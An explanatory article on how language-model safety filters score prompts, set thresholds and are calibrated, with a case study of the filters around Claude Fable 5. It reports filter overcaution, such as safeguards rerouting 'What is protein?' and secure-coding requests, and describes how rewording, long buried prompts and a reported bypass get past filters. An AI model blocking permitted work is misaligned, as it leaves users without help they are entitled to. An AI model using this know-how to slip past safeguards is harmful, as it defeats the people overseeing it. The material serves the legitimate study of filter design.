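# How safety filters for language models behave near their decision boundary

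## How a prompt filter turns text into a verdict

Developers train large language models to refuse requests that the company running the model does not want to assist, such as requests for help building weapons or breaking into computer systems. Many also run a prompt filter, a second program that judges the user's prompt before or while the model answers. The filter is a classifier that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless. It usually computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is at or above a fixed threshold, the filter acts; otherwise, the prompt goes through.

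The filter's decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score exactly equals the threshold. Most prompts fall far from it and cause no trouble. Close to it, two prompts that mean the same thing can get opposite verdicts, partly because of how the filter computes its score.

### From text to action

Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The application sends the text to the filter, which returns a score, and a line of code compares that score with the threshold. The application then acts on the result, a step separate from the filter itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open prompt filter from the company Astroware AI, leaves the choice of action to the application, which can let the prompt through, block it, ask the user to clarify, pass it to a larger model or queue it for a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research lab can therefore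 run the same filter with different thresholds.

Some companies now send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter that reroutes flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The action can also depend on the kind of harm. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a cybersecurity flag on Opus 5 can move the conversation to the older Opus 4.8, but an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger the filter with text someone else wrote.

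*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of filters for prompts in Bangla, gives a filtering rule that includes human review. The filter refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is 0.43 or more. It sends any other prompt for review if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows the rest. For example, a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.40 and a probability of 0.50 for its most likely label goes to review. The study also has a stricter deployment profile, which refuses prompts with an unsafe score of 0.35 or more and so would refuse this one.

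Many filters have more than one threshold. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) sets one for each category of risk and flags a text that reaches any of them. For such filters, "the threshold" means whichever one applies.

### Scores from a guard model

One common kind of filter is a guard model: a language model trained further to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The design goes back to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta. Its 7-billion-parameter model received an instruction containing a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, a note on whether to judge the user or the assistant, and the format of the answer. The answer had to begin with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it was "unsafe", a second line named the categories that the text violated.

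A one-word answer looks like a bare yes or no, but there is a number behind it. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a raw value, a logit, to every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The filter takes the logits of its two label words and ignores the others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual calculation, which renormalises the two values so that they sum to 1. With s for the logit of "safe" and u for the logit of "unsafe":

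score = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u))

Suppose the question about cleaning products produces a logit of 2.0 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe". Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(1.2) is 3.32, and the score is 3.32 / (7.39 + 3.32), or 0.31. The prompt passes if the threshold is 0.5, but the filter blocks it if the threshold is 0.3.

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(u) turns the formula into sigmoid(u − s), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap, −0.8 here, is the filter's own logit for the prompt. It equals the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful, if the score is read as a probability. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a logit of about −0.85, so the filter blocks the prompt by a margin of about 0.05. If the logit for "unsafe" had been 1.1, the score would have been 0.29 and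 the user would have received an answer.

Renormalising discards the total probability the model gave to its two labels. If the model puts 98% of its probability on other words, the formula can still return a score such as 0.31. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which applies the same formula to models that take images as well as text, keeps the probabilities over the full vocabulary to check for this.

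Filters differ in their label words and in how they compute the score. *Shieldstral* (2026) asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and computes the score from the values for "yes" and "no", with a threshold of 0.5. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) divides the values by a constant, the temperature, before exponentiating. A temperature of 2 would raise the cleaning question's score from 0.31 to 0.40 with no change to the prompt or the model. Whether 31% of prompts with a score of 0.31 are actually harmful depends on calibration, which the formula alone does not guarantee.

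An ordinary language model can also filter prompts when asked for a verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini models this way for comparison. The reply is a decision without a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

Guard models in use in 2026 include Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard. The last of these reasons from a policy the developer writes, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. These models are small by current standards. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Llama Guard 4 at 12 billion parameters and the largest Qwen3Guard it tested at 8 billion.

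### Scores from a probe

A guard model has to process the whole prompt a second time, which costs money. A probe avoids this by reusing numbers that the protected model computes anyway. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and squeezes the total:

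score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Engineers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the protected model. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They estimate that a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

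A guard model and a probe both end in the same formula, a weighted sum of activations. In a guard model, the weighted sum of its final activations gives the gap between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". Engineers have tuned the guard model's whole network for this task, while a probe uses activations that the protected model computes to generate its own output.

A prompt has many tokens, and the probe must combine their values into one verdict. The simplest way is to average them, but this fails badly on long prompts. Suppose 100 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt form a harmful passage. If each harmful token gets a logit of 5 and each of the others gets −2, the average is −1.93 and the score is 0.13. Using the highest logit instead gives a score of 0.99.

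How a filter combines its token scores can matter far more than a small change to its threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they buried some of these requests in very long stretches of code. A linear probe that averages token scores missed 99% of the buried requests. One of the more elaborate probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team chose a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

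### Three meanings of "near the boundary"

Researchers and companies use phrases like "near the boundary" for at least three different things.

One is closeness in score. The ShieldGemma team had more synthetic examples than it could afford to have people label, so it ran a model over them and favoured those with the smallest value of |probability − 0.5|, the ones on which the model was least sure. (It also kept 10% of the confident cases, in case the model was confidently wrong.)

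A prompt can also be close to the boundary in its text, meaning that a small edit would change the filter's verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies this idea loosely in building its training data. For each narrow type of harmful request, a language model writes a harmless version that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent.

A prompt can also be borderline because the written policy is unclear or careful people disagree about it, regardless of how the filter scores it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers and deliberately left such prompts out of its test of input moderation. The best filters in its content-moderation tests detected 93–96% of harmful items, so for prompts, that figure describes performance on clear cases.

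The three can come apart completely. The scores below are invented, for a filter with a threshold of 0.5.

| Prompt | Score | Score after a short edit | Do careful people disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a frozen process on my server?" | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.49, whatever the rewording | No |
| "How do I break into my neighbour's car?" | 0.95 | 0.06, with "own" in place of "neighbour's" | No |
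| "How much of this painkiller is fatal?" | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.08, whatever the rewording | Yes |

The server question is close to the boundary only in its score. The word "kill" raises that score, but no short edit would push it over the threshold, and no person would hesitate over the question. The car question scores far from the threshold, yet changing one word would make it a harmless request. The painkiller question could come from a worried parent or from someone in danger, so people will disagree about the right response, even though the filter allows it. An engineer who studied "hard cases" by pulling every prompt with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 would find the server question and miss the other two.

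### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a harmless prompt that the filter flags, such as the question about cleaning products when the threshold is 0.3. A false negative is a harmful prompt that the filter lets through. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly.

The false negative rate, false positive rate and flag rate have different denominators, which causes confusion. Suppose 10,000 prompts arrive, 100 of them harmful, and the filter flags 90 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. The false negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is 50 out of 9,900, or about 0.5%. The flag rate is 140 out of 10,000, or 1.4%. More than a third of the flagged prompts are harmless, even though the false positive rate is low.

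An operator can read the flag rate from the logs. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for a system they ran on real Claude traffic in December 2025. Error rates are harder to measure because somebody has to decide which prompts were harmful, and the result depends heavily on which prompts they count. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A single false positive rate for that filter could be almost anywhere between those two figures, depending on the mix of prompts.

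The filter's policy also determines what counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the filter's scope, and the scope for Fable 5 includes dual-use biology, work that could be used for good or harm. A virologist who asks an honest question about a pathogen may therefore get the weaker model, and this would not count as a false positive.

### Prompts, responses and exchanges

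A prompt filter bases its verdict on the prompt alone. Other filters can score the model's response, or the prompt and response together. The same guard model can often do all three. Inan and colleagues switched Llama Guard between classifying prompts and classifying responses by changing the wording of its instruction.

A prompt and its response can need different labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the sequel to the prompt filter described above, gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but a response that refuses, or that explains how fire investigators work, is safe. A response can also be harmful when the question is innocent, if the model answers with far too much detail.

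Response filters often run while the model is still writing, in which case they score each token instead of the whole text. Lenin and colleagues stop the response if a single token reaches 0.975 or if two in a row reach 0.70. Such a filter can stop too early, when the text would have stayed harmless, or too late, after the user has already read the harmful part. In the team's first set of training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Given pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and the team had to retrain it on examples designed to stop it from relying on the prompt.

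An exchange filter scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the response together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared one with an older pair of separate prompt and response filters by paying people to attack both. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers achieved 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange filter, about half the rate. The ratio is rough because the counts are so small. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the team doubts this made much difference.

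## How the threshold is chosen and what the choice costs

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many harmless prompts the filter will block for each harmful one it stops. Decision theory has a formula for this choice, but it requires a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. Engineers often use rules that don't state these numbers, although the rules can still imply them.

### The cost rule

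Call the cost of blocking a harmless prompt c_FP and the cost of letting a harmful one through c_FN, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a given prompt is harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of allowing it is p × c_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that a classifier should choose whichever class has the lowest expected cost. The filter should therefore block when

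p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. Among 100 prompts that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, an average of one is harmful. Blocking them all would therefore cause 99 wrongful blocks, which is as bad as the one miss that allowing them all would cause.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, points out in its lecture slides that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the decisions unchanged. The operator therefore doesn't need a figure in dollars, only the number of harmless prompts it would block to stop one harmful prompt. A threshold of 0.5 means that number is one, and few people would choose so low a number for requests about nerve agents. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive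 learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls the default of 0.5 "most likely not optimal".

The formula changes a little when correct decisions have costs too, because what counts is the extra cost of each mistake over the correct decision. This matters for filters that reroute prompts instead of refusing them. Suppose that getting an answer from a weaker model is only a fifth as bad for an honest user as a refusal. The threshold then falls from 0.01 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 99), or about 0.002. Rerouting is gentler on each user, and for that very reason the rule recommends doing it to more of them. (A harmful prompt may still get some help from the weaker model, which makes flagging it less valuable and pushes the threshold back up somewhat.)

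Above all, the rule assumes calibrated scores. A threshold of 0.01 is right only if about 1% of the prompts with that score are harmful. If the true figure is 0.1%, the filter blocks 999 harmless prompts for each harmful one, about ten times as many as the operator agreed to. Lucas Parra and co-authors showed that, with enough data, fitting a model and then applying a threshold is the best approach if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best model depends on how the operator weighs blocked harmless prompts against missed harmful ones, and an operator who changes that weighting may have to retrain the filter as well as move the threshold.

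The rule also assumes that every miss is equally harmful. Setting a separate threshold for each category of risk helps, but the harm varies within a category too. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for techniques that get past its cybersecurity filters, and the rating depends on what an attacker could do without the model. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw. Helping someone find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same help would rate zero. Finally, the formula treats the prompts as fixed, although people who want a harmful answer can reword their requests to get a lower score.

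### Rules that avoid naming a price

A company can rarely estimate how much harm a missed request for help with a weapon would cause. It can instead fix the flag rate, the share of prompts that the filter flags. Engineers run the filter on a sample of ordinary traffic, sort the prompts by score and set the threshold that gives the highest flag rate they can accept, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. This requires no harmful examples or calibration, only scores that rank prompts in a sensible order. However, the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful prompts get through. If harmful traffic doubled, an operator who kept strictly to the chosen rate would have to raise the threshold, even though a lower one would then be more useful.

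Another rule uses Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

J = share of harmful prompts caught − share of harmless prompts flagged

A perfect filter has a J of 1, and one that flags prompts at random has a J of 0. Engineers compute J at every possible threshold on a labelled test set and choose the one with the highest J.

A more cautious team may set the threshold at the lowest score given to any harmful case it knows about, so that the filter catches all of them. With 100 known cases, the chance of missing a new one is about 1 in 101, provided the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. Attackers have no reason to keep to that source. The rule is also fragile, because one odd or mislabelled example with a score of 0.02 would lower the threshold to 0.02 for every user.

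These rules can lead to very different thresholds. The invented figures below are for a filter that receives a million prompts, 100 of them harmful. The last column adds up the errors, counting each harmless prompt blocked as 1 and each harmful prompt missed as 99.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Youden's J | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 19,998 (2%) | 0.960 | 20,196 |
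| Middle | 95 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.949 | 1,495 |
| High | 80 | 100 (0.01%) | 0.800 | 2,080 |

Youden's J is highest at the low threshold, while the cost rule gives the middle one. A team limited to 500 flags would have to choose the high one. The cautious team would go below the low threshold if either of the two prompts missed there were a known case.

The low threshold catches three more harmful prompts than the middle one but wrongly flags about 19,000 more harmless prompts, or more than 6,000 for each extra catch. J is still higher at the low threshold because it gives one percentage point of harmful prompts the same weight as one percentage point of harmless prompts. In this traffic, one percentage point is a single harmful prompt or 9,999 harmless ones. Anyone who uses J here therefore treats one miss as equal to 9,999 wrongful blocks, probably without meaning to.

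### Most flags are wrong

At the middle threshold, the filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It produces about 1,095 flags per million prompts, and about 1,000 of them, or 91%, are wrong. Most flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of all prompts that are harmful, is so low. There are 9,999 harmless prompts for every harmful one, so a 0.1% error rate produces about ten false flags for each harmful prompt.

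On a test set of a million prompts, half of them harmful, the same filter would catch 475,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 500 harmless ones, so only about 0.1% of its flags would be wrong. On the real traffic, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless prompts for at least half of its flags to be right.

A threshold can be well placed even when 91% of its flags are wrong. An operator who considers one miss as bad as 99 wrongful blocks would accept this filter's average of about 10.5 wrongful flags per catch. The ratio is worse for prompts that only just reach the threshold, because they are less likely to be harmful than the other flagged prompts. Whether the result is acceptable depends mainly on what happens after a flag. Sending the 1,095 flagged prompts to a slower, better classifier takes little compute, but closing the account behind each one would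 punish about ten innocent people for every guilty one.

### Ten prompts can decide the threshold

Suppose a team wants a filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. The team collects 10,000 harmless prompts, scores them and puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the ten highest-scoring prompts, which would be different in another sample.

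With a threshold chosen this way, the true flag rate on harmless prompts will lie between about 0.05% and 0.17% in 95% of cases. On a million harmless prompts a day, that is about 500 to 1,700 wrongful flags. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of flags, so getting within 10% of the target takes nearly 400 flags, which requires nearly 400,000 harmless prompts. A target of 0.05% would require twice as many prompts.

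Someone also has to confirm that the sample is harmless. At these rates, five mislabelled prompts among the top ten would make half the evidence invalid. The sample also has to match real traffic. The Gemini-based filter in the previous section flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts were cybersecurity questions, it would flag about 44 prompts instead of 30. A conference for security engineers could change the traffic enough to cause an increase of that size, even if the filter stayed the same.

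### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that it called "stricter than would be ideal" in its launch post. It accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model quickly. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as for distillation (using one model's answers to train another), and sent these requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

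Anthropic reports that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions, which is different from the share of prompts flagged. If every session had 20 prompts and prompts were flagged at random, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of prompts were flagged. But flags are not random, and a biologist might see one in every session even if a novelist never does.

The day after the launch, a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The question worked normally by the time the article appeared. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* collected similar complaints from security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that the model refused anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security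 specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the filters. Several organizations that test AI models could not evaluate Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

Another complaint was about secrecy. Anthropic had planned to give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. It dropped the plan within days and switched to a visible filter. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Visibility also matters for setting a threshold, because users can't report a false positive they never notice.

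On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, explains the company's approach and includes a diagram that orders requests from benign to harmful. The filters block harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as a band of probably benign ones that Anthropic calls the safety margin. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

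The diagram also shows why Anthropic wanted a wider margin. A request that gets through a small gap in the filters may still fall inside the margin, where the answer does little harm. More serious bypasses allow one specific harmful behaviour or a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the mildest group because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Fable 5 came back stricter on ordinary programming than it was at launch.

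A follow-up post from Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the margin |
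| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, although the margin catches some |

Secure coding, the subject of Suiche's complaint, is in the last row, so by Anthropic's own account the filters were blocking some work that the policy allows.

### Moving the threshold or retraining the filter

The diagram shows a boundary sliding along a fixed line of prompts. When engineers move a threshold, every prompt keeps its score, and the filter classifies differently only those that score between the old threshold and the new one. Retraining changes the scores themselves, so the order of the prompts can change too.

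Suppose a filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold of 0.20. A school question about proteins scores 0.30 and a request for help modifying a virus scores 0.25, so the filter blocks both. Raising the threshold to 0.35 would let both through. No threshold can allow the school question while blocking the virus request, because the more dangerous prompt has the lower score. Only retraining can fix this, for example by moving the school question's score to 0.02 and the virus request's to 0.60.

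Elkan proved that changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as moving the threshold, so it can be hard to tell from outside which of the two a company has done. For example, engineers can make a threshold of 0.5 behave like one of 0.01 by keeping only one in 99 of the harmless examples in the training data. Elkan advised leaving the training data alone and adjusting the decision afterwards.

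Anthropic has not said which method produced the wide margin at launch. It wrote that it had "tuned" the safeguards and could adjust the size of the margin, which is consistent with either method. Before the July return, it added a newly trained classifier.

For the biology update of August 7, Anthropic also retrained the classifier. It rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, asked experts for comments and built new training data from the rules. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly stayed with Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, though some margin remained. In the text, however, the company attributes the change to a classifier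 that had become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

Anthropic changed its policy when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), anyone could now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filters still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Anthropic also chose "a wider safety margin" because the new model was better at cybersecurity. This is consistent with the cost rule, since a miss does more harm when the model is more capable. The company still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 had.

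The filters can have a wider margin and still produce fewer false positives if the new policy and the filter updates moved many harmless requests far enough from the boundary that even the wider margin catches fewer of them. The card does not state how wide the margin is or what it is wider than, and it mentions no change of threshold.

The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9 and blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. The article does not attribute the fall to a new threshold or a new classifier. Raising the threshold on an unchanged classifier can only let more through, so equal robustness points to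 retraining or a narrower policy. This inference is weak because a test can miss a small loss of protection. Fable 5.1's filters had already caught every example on one of Anthropic's tests of harmful cybersecurity requests, and a perfect score does little to show whether a filter could be loosened without missing harmful requests.

The margin therefore has less effect in December 2026 than it had at launch, but its width is not public. If the August and November figures for biology can be combined, about 9 switches remain for every 100 that occurred before the August update. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have used different traffic. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

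### Whether the margin was worth it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the launch on the grounds that Anthropic was not going to release the model without strong filters, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was getting it every time. For most users this argument is hard to rebut, because even someone whose every request ended up with Opus 4.8 could have gone on using it directly at a lower price.

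Under the cost rule, the margin also looks less excessive than the complaints suggest. Suppose one session in 10,000 involved a serious attempt to cause harm, and the filters caught it while flagging 5% of all sessions. Anthropic would then divert about 499 other sessions to a weaker model for each catch. Many people would accept a far worse ratio if the harm were a biological weapon, but they might not accept this one for a routine software flaw that other models can already find.

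Some evidence suggests that the stricter filters gave real protection. SC Media reports an internal test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete an offensive cybersecurity task. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. But the comparison covers all of Fable 5's safeguards together, and the tasks were mostly simple, so the results don't show how much the margin contributed.

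The complaint against the margin is strongest for people who work in the affected fields. An average of 5% doesn't help a security engineer whose whole job falls inside the band, particularly when the filters exist to protect the systems that engineer defends. Anthropic has responded by giving vetted biologists and security specialists access with looser filters. This makes sense under the cost rule, because a virology request from a known vaccine laboratory is less likely to be harmful than the same words from a stranger. The text alone doesn't show who sent the request, and neither moving the threshold nor retraining the filter can supply that information.

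A wide margin has another drawback, which the Amazon episode illustrates. It makes the filter block more harmless behaviour, so more harmless behaviour counts as a breach when someone gets around the filter. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, yet its discovery led to the model being withdrawn for more than two weeks. Two months after the model returned, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

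Mowshowitz's argument also works only when a wide margin is enough to make a release acceptable. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in late November that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

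## What a score near the threshold means

The cost rule works only if scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the prompts that score 0.3 are harmful, for example. Most guard models that researchers have tested are poorly calibrated. The usual measure of calibration error also gives little weight to scores near the threshold.

### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) starts from the filter's confidence, which is the probability of the label it chose. With a threshold of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.31 gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.69. With only two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5, and it is lowest for the prompts closest to the threshold.

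Engineers sort a set of labelled texts into bins by confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. The invented figures below are for a filter tested on 1,000 prompts.

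| Confidence | Prompts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 7 points |

The ECE is 9.5%, and most of it comes from the top bin. Suppose only 30% of the verdicts in the lowest bin were right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The ECE would rise only to 12%, because so few prompts are in that bin. A filter can therefore have a respectable ECE even if its scores near the threshold are useless.

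A single average can also hide whether a filter tends to flag harmless items or miss harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same mixture of prompts, responses and other statements, about half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest overall errors among the general-purpose models, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

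Calibration also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, and an operator then runs it on traffic in which one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. If the harmful and harmless prompts each resemble those in the test set, the odds of harm at any given score are 9,999 times lower than before, so a score of 0.99 now means about a 1% chance of harm. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a wrongful block should block any prompt with at least a 1% chance of harm, which for this filter means a threshold of about 0.99.

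### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guard models' calibration in October 2024, covering nine models and 12 public datasets. For the six models that could judge prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. The team considers anything above 10% poor. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90–100%, far more than their accuracy justified. The team did not find the two Aegis guards or MD-Judge overconfident.

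The results varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 68% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks on language models. On one large set of test prompts, it missed 61% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, so a confident "safe" from such a filter is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

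The team also tested the filters on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had the highest F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right. Its F1 was 92.8%, but its ECE was still 34.9%, and Llama Guard's was 69.3%.

WildGuard's F1 and ECE are hard to explain by overconfidence alone. If the F1 is for the harmful class, at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can add at most about 13 points to the ECE. At least 21 points would then have to come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. If both figures describe the same verdicts, many jailbreak prompts must have scored only just above the threshold. This would be odd for a filter with such extreme scores on ordinary prompts, so the ECE may need checking.

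Guard models released since then are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on four sets of prompts and three sets of responses. The table gives the average ECE for five of the models.

| Guard model | Year | Prompts | Responses | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2024 | 7.5% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
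| WildGuard (7B) | 2024 | 13.9% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | 11.9% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 2025 | 17.6% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 2026 | 10.1% | 7.0% | 8.8% |

Llama Guard 4 is worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on both prompts and responses. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest overall error of all 13 models, but Llama Guard 3 has a lower error on prompts. Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two results is its logit.

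These errors are lower than the ones from 2024, but that isn't evidence of progress, because errors can only be compared safely within a study. On the three prompt datasets that the two studies share, Llama Guard 3 averaged 14.1% in the older study and 7.5% in the newer one. The guard model was the same, so the difference must come from how the teams ran it or computed the error.

Lek and colleagues also report the average negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Lower is better, and a filter that gave every text a score of 0.5 would get 0.69. Llama Guard 3 gets 0.47. Llama Guard 4 gets 1.69 even though most of its verdicts are right, so it must sometimes give the correct label almost no probability.

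Guard models still tend to be better calibrated than general-purpose models used as filters. In Hu's tests, the four guards had calibration errors between 7.6% and 17.8%, while the general-purpose models averaged 20.5%. The two best guards had an advantage because their training data overlapped with some of the tests.

### When nearly every score is 0 or 1

An overconfident filter rarely gives a score near the middle of the range. Lek and colleagues showed prompts to the guard models a tenth at a time and recomputed the score at each step. The score often jumped from near 0 to near 1 when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" caused such a jump, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the verdict.

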